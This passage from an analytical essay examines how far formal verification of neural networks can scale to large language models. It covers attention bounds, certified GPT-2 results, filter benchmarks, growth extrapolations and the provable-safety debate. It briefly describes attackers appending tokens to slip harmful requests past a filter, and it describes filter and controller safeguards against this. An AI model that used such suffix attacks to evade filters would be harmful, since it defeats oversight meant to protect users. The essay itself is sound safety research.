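The lowest possible weighted average in an attention step can be found exactly if each token's score varies independently within its own range, because raising a token's score always pulls the average towards that token's value. The average is therefore lowest when every token with a value below it has its highest score and every token with a value above it has its lowest. A verifier can sort the tokens by value and try each cut-off point, checking about n cases for n tokens instead of 2ⁿ. But the result is exact only for this one step. In a real model,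 the scores all depend on the same input, so many combinations within their separate ranges can never occur.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, both of which change with the input. If a verifier can show only that the standard deviation lies between 0.1 and 2, it must allow for the division multiplying the numbers by anything from 0.5 to 10. The competition's vision transformers avoid this by using batch normalisation. They also have only two or three layers, while the smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks with layer normalisation.

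The exponentials and divisions in softmax and layer normalisation also rule out an exact mixed-integer linear program, as *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) explains. The paper compares bound propagation with an exact solver on a small ReLU network, where both give the same radius. For a transformer with softmax and layer normalisation, it has no exact answer to compare with, so it uses an attack to find an upper limit. The true radius lies between the proved radius and that limit.

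*Vertex-Softmax* reports that Liao and colleagues (2023) encoded attention exactly for transformers that use sparsemax, a piecewise linear substitute for softmax. Attention in these transformers still multiplies variables together, so the solver has to handle quadratic constraints as well as whole-number variables. The result does not apply to standard language models, which use softmax.

### When splitting still gives an answer

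Splitting the input region into smaller pieces can settle most queries for smooth functions, even though a verifier never runs out of splits, as long as the bounds become exact as the pieces shrink. If the property holds with some margin, the error on every piece eventually falls below that margin, which completes the proof. If an input violates the property by some margin, nearby inputs violate it too, and the search will eventually find one. The search may run forever only if the network's worst-case output lies exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating the property.

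The function x(1 − x) shows how the margin matters. Its largest value between x = 0 and x = 1 is 0.25, at x = ½. On a piece from a to b, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of b(1 − a). Ten equal pieces are enough to prove that the function never exceeds 0.3, and 50 are enough for 0.26. No finite number of pieces is enough for 0.25 itself, because a piece that contains ½ always has a bound above 0.25.

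This argument requires the function to be continuous. If a model switches between groups of parameters, its output can jump at the switching point, and using smaller pieces does not make the jump smaller. The verifier would have to treat each side of the switch as a separate case.

The number of inputs is the larger problem in practice, as it is for images. Even in the smallest GPT-2, the embedding of a single token has 768 numbers. Some methods that pass whole sets of values through a network can in principle give complete answers, but *Vertex-Softmax* notes that nobody has yet demonstrated this for full-scale softmax attention.

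### Discrete tokens

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. A verifier can allow small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words, but most of the resulting lists correspond to no text. Alternatively, it can allow a list of word substitutions, as *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) does with synonyms.

Substitutions multiply quickly. With five possible words in each of 20 positions, there are about 95 trillion sentences. To avoid checking them one by one, a verifier can enclose all their embeddings in a single region, such as a zonotope. A zonotope is the set of points

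c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ, with every β between −1 and 1,

where c is its centre and each g is a direction. A box is a zonotope whose directions run along the axes. If two neurons depend on the same β, the verifier can take this into account, which interval arithmetic cannot do. The region still contains many points that match no sentence, so a property may fail in the region even though it holds for every real sentence.

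Discrete inputs also have an advantage, because there are only finitely many of them. For a small enough model, running every input is a complete method. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. Lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, give about 17 million inputs, so a computer can run them all and get the exact accuracy.

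Gross and colleagues aimed to find much shorter proofs by using an understanding of how the network works. These proofs gave lower bounds on its accuracy, which were tighter when the explanation matched the network more closely. But the small errors that an explanation leaves out add up, and the researchers saw this as a serious obstacle for larger models. Running every input is infeasible for GPT-2, because its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens.

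### Repeated generation

A classifier runs once per input, but a language model runs once for every token it writes, each time on text that includes its earlier output. If all the prompts in a region lead to the same first token, the verifier can add that token to each of them and continue. If two tokens are possible at every step, a reply of 100 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰ versions.

Most chatbots also choose each token at random according to its probability. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, the model could write any text. The property "the model never writes this sentence" would then be false for every model, so a useful property would have to limit the sentence's probability instead.

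*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies this approach to a version of GPT-2 that plans the sequence of operations for a part. The method builds a Markov chain (a table of possible steps and their probabilities) that covers only some of the model's possible outputs. The program PRISM then computes the probability that the chain reaches a given outcome. If the chain covers 97% of the probability, including 1% that leads to a faulty plan, the true probability of a faulty plan is between 1% and 4%, because the remaining 3% could be all good or all faulty. The interval is guaranteed, but only for one input at a time, not for a region of prompts.

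### The closest results on language models

For GPT-2, the most direct counterpart to local robustness is keeping the same next-token prediction when the embeddings change slightly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests this on 50 samples at each of three radii. Computing how all 50,257 scores respond to the input would be intractable, so the method tracks only some of them in detail. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40% of the samples.

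These certificates depend on a safety factor, so they are not proofs. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples at this radius, but tests found some false certificates. A factor of 2 removed every error found in 150 checks on GPT-2 and 300 on BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million parameters. This is good evidence for the method, but tests can miss errors that a proof would rule out.

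*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the zonotope methods of the verifier CORA to GPT-2, using sound but incomplete bounds. This took about 1.4 minutes per sample and block.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gives an exact result at the scale of GPT-2, but for a modified model. It uses a solver to check a claim about closing quotation marks. The researchers constructed the component being checked, so the proof does not describe how the original GPT-2 does the task. The proof also covers only a specified set of prompts and candidate tokens, and the researchers report a counterexample outside that set.

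Verification also gets harder as texts get longer. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports an early test on a small recurrent model that reads text one character at a time. The test measured how far one character's embedding could move, as a radius, with the verifier still able to prove that a later prediction was unaffected. On six samples, the simpler bounds could not prove any radius when the character was 128 or more places back. More careful bounds proved radii of 0.042 to 0.115 even at 1,024 places, but took 135 seconds instead of 3. In a first run, attacks had found no harmful change within a radius of 10 at distances of eight places or more, so the provable radius may be a hundred times smaller than the true one.

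| Work | Model | Property | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | One-layer transformers | Accuracy at finding the largest number | Only when running every input |
| *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* | Small recurrent model | Prediction survives a change to one character's embedding | No |
| *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | GPT-2, 124M | Same next token after a small change to embeddings | No, relies on a safety factor |
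| *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* | GPT-2, 124M | Bounds on the model's possible values | No, but sound |
| *Probabilistic Model Checking* | Specialised GPT-2 | Probability of an outcome for one input | No, gives a guaranteed interval |
| *Towards Verifiable Transformers* | Modified model at GPT-2 scale | Closing quotation marks | Yes, on declared prompts |

Two of the NeuralSAT developers, Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, are also working on larger models. In 2026, they and Thanh Le published *ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models*, which Ladner and colleagues cite. An abstract domain is a way of enclosing all the values a network could produce. Without splitting, such enclosures are incomplete.

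The 2026 competition also included a benchmark called smart_turn_multimodal, with 50 queries about a single network. The name suggests that the network judges when a speaker in a conversation has finished, which would make it a classifier and not a text generator. Ladner and colleagues don't give its size or properties. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 queries, but its totals for the extended track imply that at most 11 of the answers were proofs and the rest were counterexamples.

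### "Never helps with harm" is not a query

Even a verifier that could handle a network of any size would need a precisely stated property. A typical query gives a range for each input and a linear condition on the outputs. "The model never helps anyone cause harm" provides neither. Harmful requests do not correspond to a range for each embedding coordinate, because the same request can appear in any language, in code or spread over a long conversation. Whether a reply is harmful depends on its meaning, who is asking and what they already know.

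A more expressive query language doesn't solve this. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one query, so an engineer could attach a second network that scores replies for harm and require the score to stay low. But the proof would only bound that score, so any harmful reply that the second network scores as safe would satisfy the property.

The guarantees researchers offer for large language models are narrower than a proof about the model's own computation for every input in a region. *Vertex-Softmax* lists statistical guarantees over a distribution of prompts, monitors that enforce explicit rules while a system runs, and guarantees about a filter placed around the model.

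The filter guarantee comes from Erase-and-Check, a method by Kumar and colleagues. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. The method deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that request, the method catches every such attack. The guarantee holds for a language model of any size, but it depends on how accurately the filter classifies requests without added tokens.

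### Verifying a small component instead

A common reply is that engineers could verify a small monitor that screens the model's inputs, or a small controller that makes the final decision on its actions, instead of the whole model. The competition's safeNLP benchmark is a good test of this idea because its creators suggest that verified networks could serve as filters for larger language systems.

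The benchmark covers two tasks: recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, and recognising requests for medical advice. The first is motivated by European law, which requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Casadio et al. write in *NLP verification towards a general methodology for certifying robustness* that, in theory, the part of the system that recognises the question would have to be 100% accurate.

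The verified part is a very small classifier, with 128 ReLUs, two outputs and 4,226 parameters. A pretrained transformer, Sentence-BERT, first converts each sentence into numbers, and the classifier receives 30 numbers per sentence. Each query starts from a sentence the classifier should recognise and uses variants of it with changed characters, changed words or entirely new wording. The property to verify is that the classifier recognises every point in the smallest box around the variants' embeddings.

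The classifier is small enough for α,β-CROWN to decide all 1,080 queries within a limit of 20 seconds each. It proved 418 and found counterexamples for the other 662, or 61%. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that Sentence-BERT would convert into that list. So the result doesn't show that the classifier fails on real text in 61% of cases.

The 418 proofs have a similar weakness. They cover a new paraphrase only if its embedding falls inside the box, which depends on Sentence-BERT, and nobody has verified Sentence-BERT. If someone finds a wording that Sentence-BERT places outside the box, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover that wording.

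The property is also one-sided, since a classifier that flagged every sentence, including "What time is it?", would satisfy all 1,080 queries. A usable filter must also let ordinary sentences through, but the benchmark has no queries about that, so engineers would have to test it separately.

The safeNLP results therefore support only part of the reply. A small component can be easy to verify, but if its inputs come from a large unverified network, the guarantee doesn't cover how that network encodes the text. Verifying the encoder too would bring back the problems of attention, layer normalisation and discrete tokens.

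Small components are more promising where the inputs have a physical meaning, as in the ACAS Xu networks and the cersyve certificates. If a language model proposed commands for a machine with such a certificate, a verified controller could reject any command that would take the machine out of the safe set. The guarantee would still depend on accurate sensors and a correct model of the machine, but nobody would have to verify the language model. This works because "too close to another aircraft" can be defined in numbers, but nobody has found a comparable definition for harmful advice.

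## Can the past growth be extrapolated?

Extrapolating the past decade's growth gives a date between 2029 and 2046 for exact verification of a trillion-parameter network, about the size of Kimi K2.5, depending on the years and the measure chosen. Another reasonable choice gives no date. The calculation is ordinary compound growth, so the spread comes entirely from the choice of data points.

### The arithmetic

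In 2017, Reluplex decided queries about networks with 13,305 parameters. VGG-16, with 138 million, entered the competition in 2022. The record therefore grew by a factor of about 10,400 in five years, or 6.4 a year. A trillion is about 7,200 times 138 million, and at this rate the remaining growth would take

ln 7,200 / ln 6.4 ≈ 4.8 years.

Counting from 2026, this gives 2031 for a trillion parameters. But the same calculation in 2022 would have given a date around the end of 2026, with a record of about 225 billion parameters in 2026. The record is still 138 million, about 1,600 times smaller.

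Averaging the growth over the whole period from 2017 to 2026 lowers the rate to 2.8 a year and moves the projected date to 2035. No date can be projected from 2022 to 2026 alone, because there was no growth in those years.

The 2022 date is uncertain because it is when Bak proposed the benchmark, and a VGG-16 query could have been settled earlier. ImageStar, the method behind two of the competition's tools, dates from 2020. If someone used it that year to settle a VGG-16 query exactly, the record grew 22-fold a year for three years and then not at all for six. Extrapolating that growth from 2020 would have predicted a trillion parameters in 2023. The nine-year average would still be 2.8-fold a year, because it depends only on the first and last points.

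Measured in ReLUs, the record followed a different curve, rising from 300 in 2017 to about 13.6 million in VGG-16, an average of 8.5-fold a year. Much of the increase came within about a year of Reluplex, when Tjeng and colleagues decided queries about a network with 107,496 ReLUs. This series can't be used to predict when language models could be exactly verified, because most of them use smooth activation functions and have no ReLUs.

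A third option is to follow the largest network on which a verifier decides most of a set of hard queries. The ACAS Xu networks can serve as the starting point, because the general-purpose solvers of 2017 failed on most queries about them. The later point is the larger of the two networks in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which has 3.8 million parameters. In 2026, α,β-CROWN decided 160 of the benchmark's 200 queries. Each network has 100 queries, so at least 60 of the 160 concern the larger one. The benchmark dates from 2022, and β-CROWN, published in 2021, can already prove most of the queries that have no known counterexample.

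| Measure | 2017 | Later record | Yearly growth up to the record | Yearly growth, 2017–2026 | Trillion parameters, counting from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, any decided queries | 13,305 | 138M (2022) | 6.4× | 2.8× | 2031 or 2035 |
| The same, if VGG-16 dates from 2020 | 13,305 | 138M (2020) | 22× | 2.8× | 2029 or 2035 |
| ReLUs, any decided queries | 300 | 13.6M (2022) | 8.5× | 3.3× | – |
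| Parameters, most hard queries decided | 13,305 | 3.8M (2022) | 3.1× | 1.9× | 2037 or 2046 |

Even the last row is probably too optimistic for language models, because the CIFAR-100 networks contain no attention. The larger vision transformer has 76,000 parameters, and growing from there to a trillion at the rates in the last row would take another 14 to 26 years. Those rates come from other architectures, though, and the transformer benchmark has no earlier, smaller network from which to calculate a rate for transformers.

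### Selection, easy queries and time limits

Every row of the table is based on two data points, too few to distinguish steady growth from a single jump. The parameter record looks more like a jump, because nobody has added a larger network to the competition since VGG-16. The record therefore depends on which networks people propose as well as on what verifiers can do.

The choice of networks can also hide progress. The competition's largest network for rules about whole situations is still the ACAS Xu network, so by that measure the limit has not grown since 2017, even though queries that took Reluplex hours now take seconds.

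Easy queries inflate the parameter and ReLU curves, since most of the VGG-16 proofs were quick. The curve for hard queries is less affected, although the way the CIFAR-100 networks were trained probably made them easier to verify than most networks.

The competition's six-hour limit per benchmark restricts how far all the curves can rise. Even if running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, which is a very generous assumption, a proof that takes nine seconds on VGG-16 would take 18 hours on a trillion-parameter network. That is three times the limit for the whole benchmark. The slowest VGG-16 proof would take about three months. The weights alone would fill 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the largest GPU the competition offers has 24 gigabytes of memory. Under these rules, the competition could not record a trillion-parameter result, however good the verifiers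 became.

The best measure of capability is the share of a fixed set of hard queries that verifiers decide within a fixed time. Between 2021 and 2025, better algorithms cut the number of undecided queries by about a quarter on CIFAR-100 and two fifths on TinyImageNet. If those rates continued, halving the number still undecided would take about ten years on CIFAR-100 and five on TinyImageNet. Both estimates are rough, because they are based on 12 queries for CIFAR-100 and 9 for TinyImageNet.

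A drawback of this measure for forecasting is that it holds the network fixed, so it contains no information about larger ones. Forecasting size would require a series of increasingly large networks with the same architecture and training, and a record of the largest one verifiers can handle each year. Kaulen's certified-training benchmark has two networks in such a series for each classifier, a standard version and a wide one. The effect of the extra width depended on the radius, so a single growth rate would be unreliable.

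### Proving something smaller than the network

The best-known advocates of provable safety do not rely on any of these curves, because they mostly want to prove things about programs other than the large network. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that AI will "soon" make it feasible to build powerful systems that provably meet human requirements. They expect such systems to consist mainly of ordinary code with a machine-checkable proof. They write that the deployed programs "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify.

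They divide the work into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithm or knowledge needed.
2. Write the specification that the code must meet.
3. Write the code.
4. Prove that the code meets the specification.

Neural networks already do the first step better than people for many tasks, such as translation. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the second step, with help from AI. The third and fourth steps are the hard ones. People have produced a whole operating-system kernel, seL4, with a proof of its properties, but this took enormous effort, so AI would have to take over that work.

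Their optimism comes from a different trend, the improvement of AI at proving theorems. In 2020, an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a test from the Metamath library, and in 2022 a system from Meta proved 82.6%. Checking a proof is mechanical and takes little computation, even though finding it may take great skill, so people could accept a proof from an AI system that they don't trust.

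*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) places fewer restrictions on the network. Its framework has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an action, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces the guarantee. The proof can cover the AI system itself or only its output. If it covers only the output, the system can remain a black box.

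Suppose a trillion-parameter model plans a route for a delivery drone. Proving that this route stays ten metres from every building on the map is a geometry problem, and it is equally hard whether a language model or a person planned the route. The network would have to be verified only to prove that every route it could plan is safe. However, checking routes individually requires a new proof for each one, and each proof relies on the map being accurate.

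Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If a plan is proved safe for n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the plan should be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If errors are independent and occur in one step out of a thousand on average, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is only 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. An exact proof can therefore give a weak guarantee, whatever the size of the network.

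Where a full proof is out of reach, they would accept a proven limit on the probability of failure, or a proof that the system approaches safe behaviour as it gets more data or computing time. They concede that proofs are hard to produce even for fairly simple programs. They hope automated reasoning will improve along with AI in general, so that the ability to verify systems grows as the systems do.

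### The sceptics' case

Most sceptics accept that AI will get better at finding proofs. Their main objection concerns the specification and the world model, which are needed before anything can be proved. A standard example is a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that it never produces anything harmful, someone would first have to define harm and predict what any given sequence does in a human body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

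Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for an accurate model to exist. This second reply is not fully convincing, because a network may predict the world well without providing a model that anyone can inspect. On their scale for world models, a black-box simulator ranks just one level above having no model.

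A second objection is about usefulness. *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace other safety work, and argues that developers who used it instead of generally capable AI would be unable to compete. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that AI could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as code. That requires understanding the large network well enough to translate it, so scale matters here too. The evidence so far is discouraging, since the unexplained parts added up even in the small transformers that Gross and colleagues studied. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that the translation may require human-level AI, by which time the method could be too late.

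*The Alignment Trap* (2025) accepts that Reluplex showed promise on bounded problems but uses complexity theory to argue that such methods meet fundamental scaling limits as systems become more capable. Worst-case results like these are a good reason to doubt that one method will handle every network. However, they do not give a size at which verification stops working, and developers can choose networks and properties that avoid the worst case.

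*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a limit that more computing power would not remove. A formal system can capture only a limited amount of information, and some of the cases it is meant to decide contain more. The argument covers any sound verification system whose proofs a computer could list. A complete verifier for ReLU networks, running in exact arithmetic, is such a system, yet it decides every query after finitely many splits. The limit must therefore concern a wider class of properties than the ones in the competition, so it gives no reason to expect the growth in network size to stop.

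### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Recent assessments are more cautious than those of 2023 and tend to avoid giving dates. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave, though further work may change this. The proposals it lists include proving properties of AI-written code and of the measures used to contain an AI system, both of which are smaller targets than the system itself.

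*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) proposes proving a limit on the failure rate of robots and vehicles rather than proving that they never fail, partly because formal methods scale poorly. These systems often need a failure rate below one in a million. Showing that with 95% confidence by testing alone takes about three million independent trials without a failure, and any change to the system could mean repeating them.

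Verification researchers have not offered a timetable either. In the 2026 competition report, Kaulen warns that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for robust image classifiers, which are far smaller than language models. Ladner and colleagues suggest changes for future competitions, including less tuning of tools and more rigorous soundness checks, but set no target for network size.

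The most specific optimistic claim is about software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that coding agents could make formal verification practical for much of the infrastructure around AI. Few engineers have been able to use the tools, and agents could do the laborious part. The agenda proposes verifying properties that people can state precisely, such as which files a process may read or whether an agent can act outside approved systems. According to the agenda, some risks would probably remain.

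### Could AI break the trend?

Optimists were right about AI's ability to find proofs. In 2024, some advocates of provable safety expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reports that AI succeeds at verified programming 27% of the time in the language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, and he predicts rapid improvement. He also describes an effort to verify the messaging app Signal, and urges developers to stop assuming that they must deploy the neural network itself. High success rates in Dafny would support deploying verified programs instead, but they are little evidence of how large a network anyone can verify, because the programs are not trained networks.

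There is little direct evidence on network verification. The AI-written verifier Vibecheck did not extend the existing limit on proofs, and the new 3-SAT algorithms do not help at realistic sizes.

Whether AI can do better depends on the kind of improvement it finds. Faster code helps with networks like VGG-16, where a proof may need few cases but each takes a lot of computation. Where the number of cases is the obstacle, the improvement has to come from tighter bounds, a better way to divide the problem, or networks that are easier to verify. Certified training already produces such networks, but they are less accurate. AI could conceivably find a way to produce them that sacrifices less accuracy, but nobody has yet shown one.

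Human researchers have recently found one promising way to divide the problem. Duong et al., in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, present CoVeNN, which cuts a large network into parts so that the verifier doesn't need memory for all of it at once. For a network in two halves, the method works roughly like this:

1. Choose a set A that should contain every output of the first half.
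2. Prove that the first half never produces anything outside A.
3. Prove that the second half satisfies the property for every input in A.
4. If either proof fails, adjust A and try again.

The first proof fails if A is too small, and the second may fail if A is so large that it includes values the first half never produces. Finding a set in between is the difficult part, and a poor choice loses the same kind of information as interval arithmetic.

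On 140 properties of seven networks, CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many problems as the best existing tools. Those tools therefore did badly on this test, verifying at most about 20 of the 140. The result still suggests that memory was a major constraint on them for these networks, but it does not mean that CoVeNN can handle networks seven times as large.

Splitting a language model into blocks would save memory in the same way, but each block would still contain attention. An advance that helped verify language models would therefore probably appear first in results on the competition's two small vision transformers, which also use attention.
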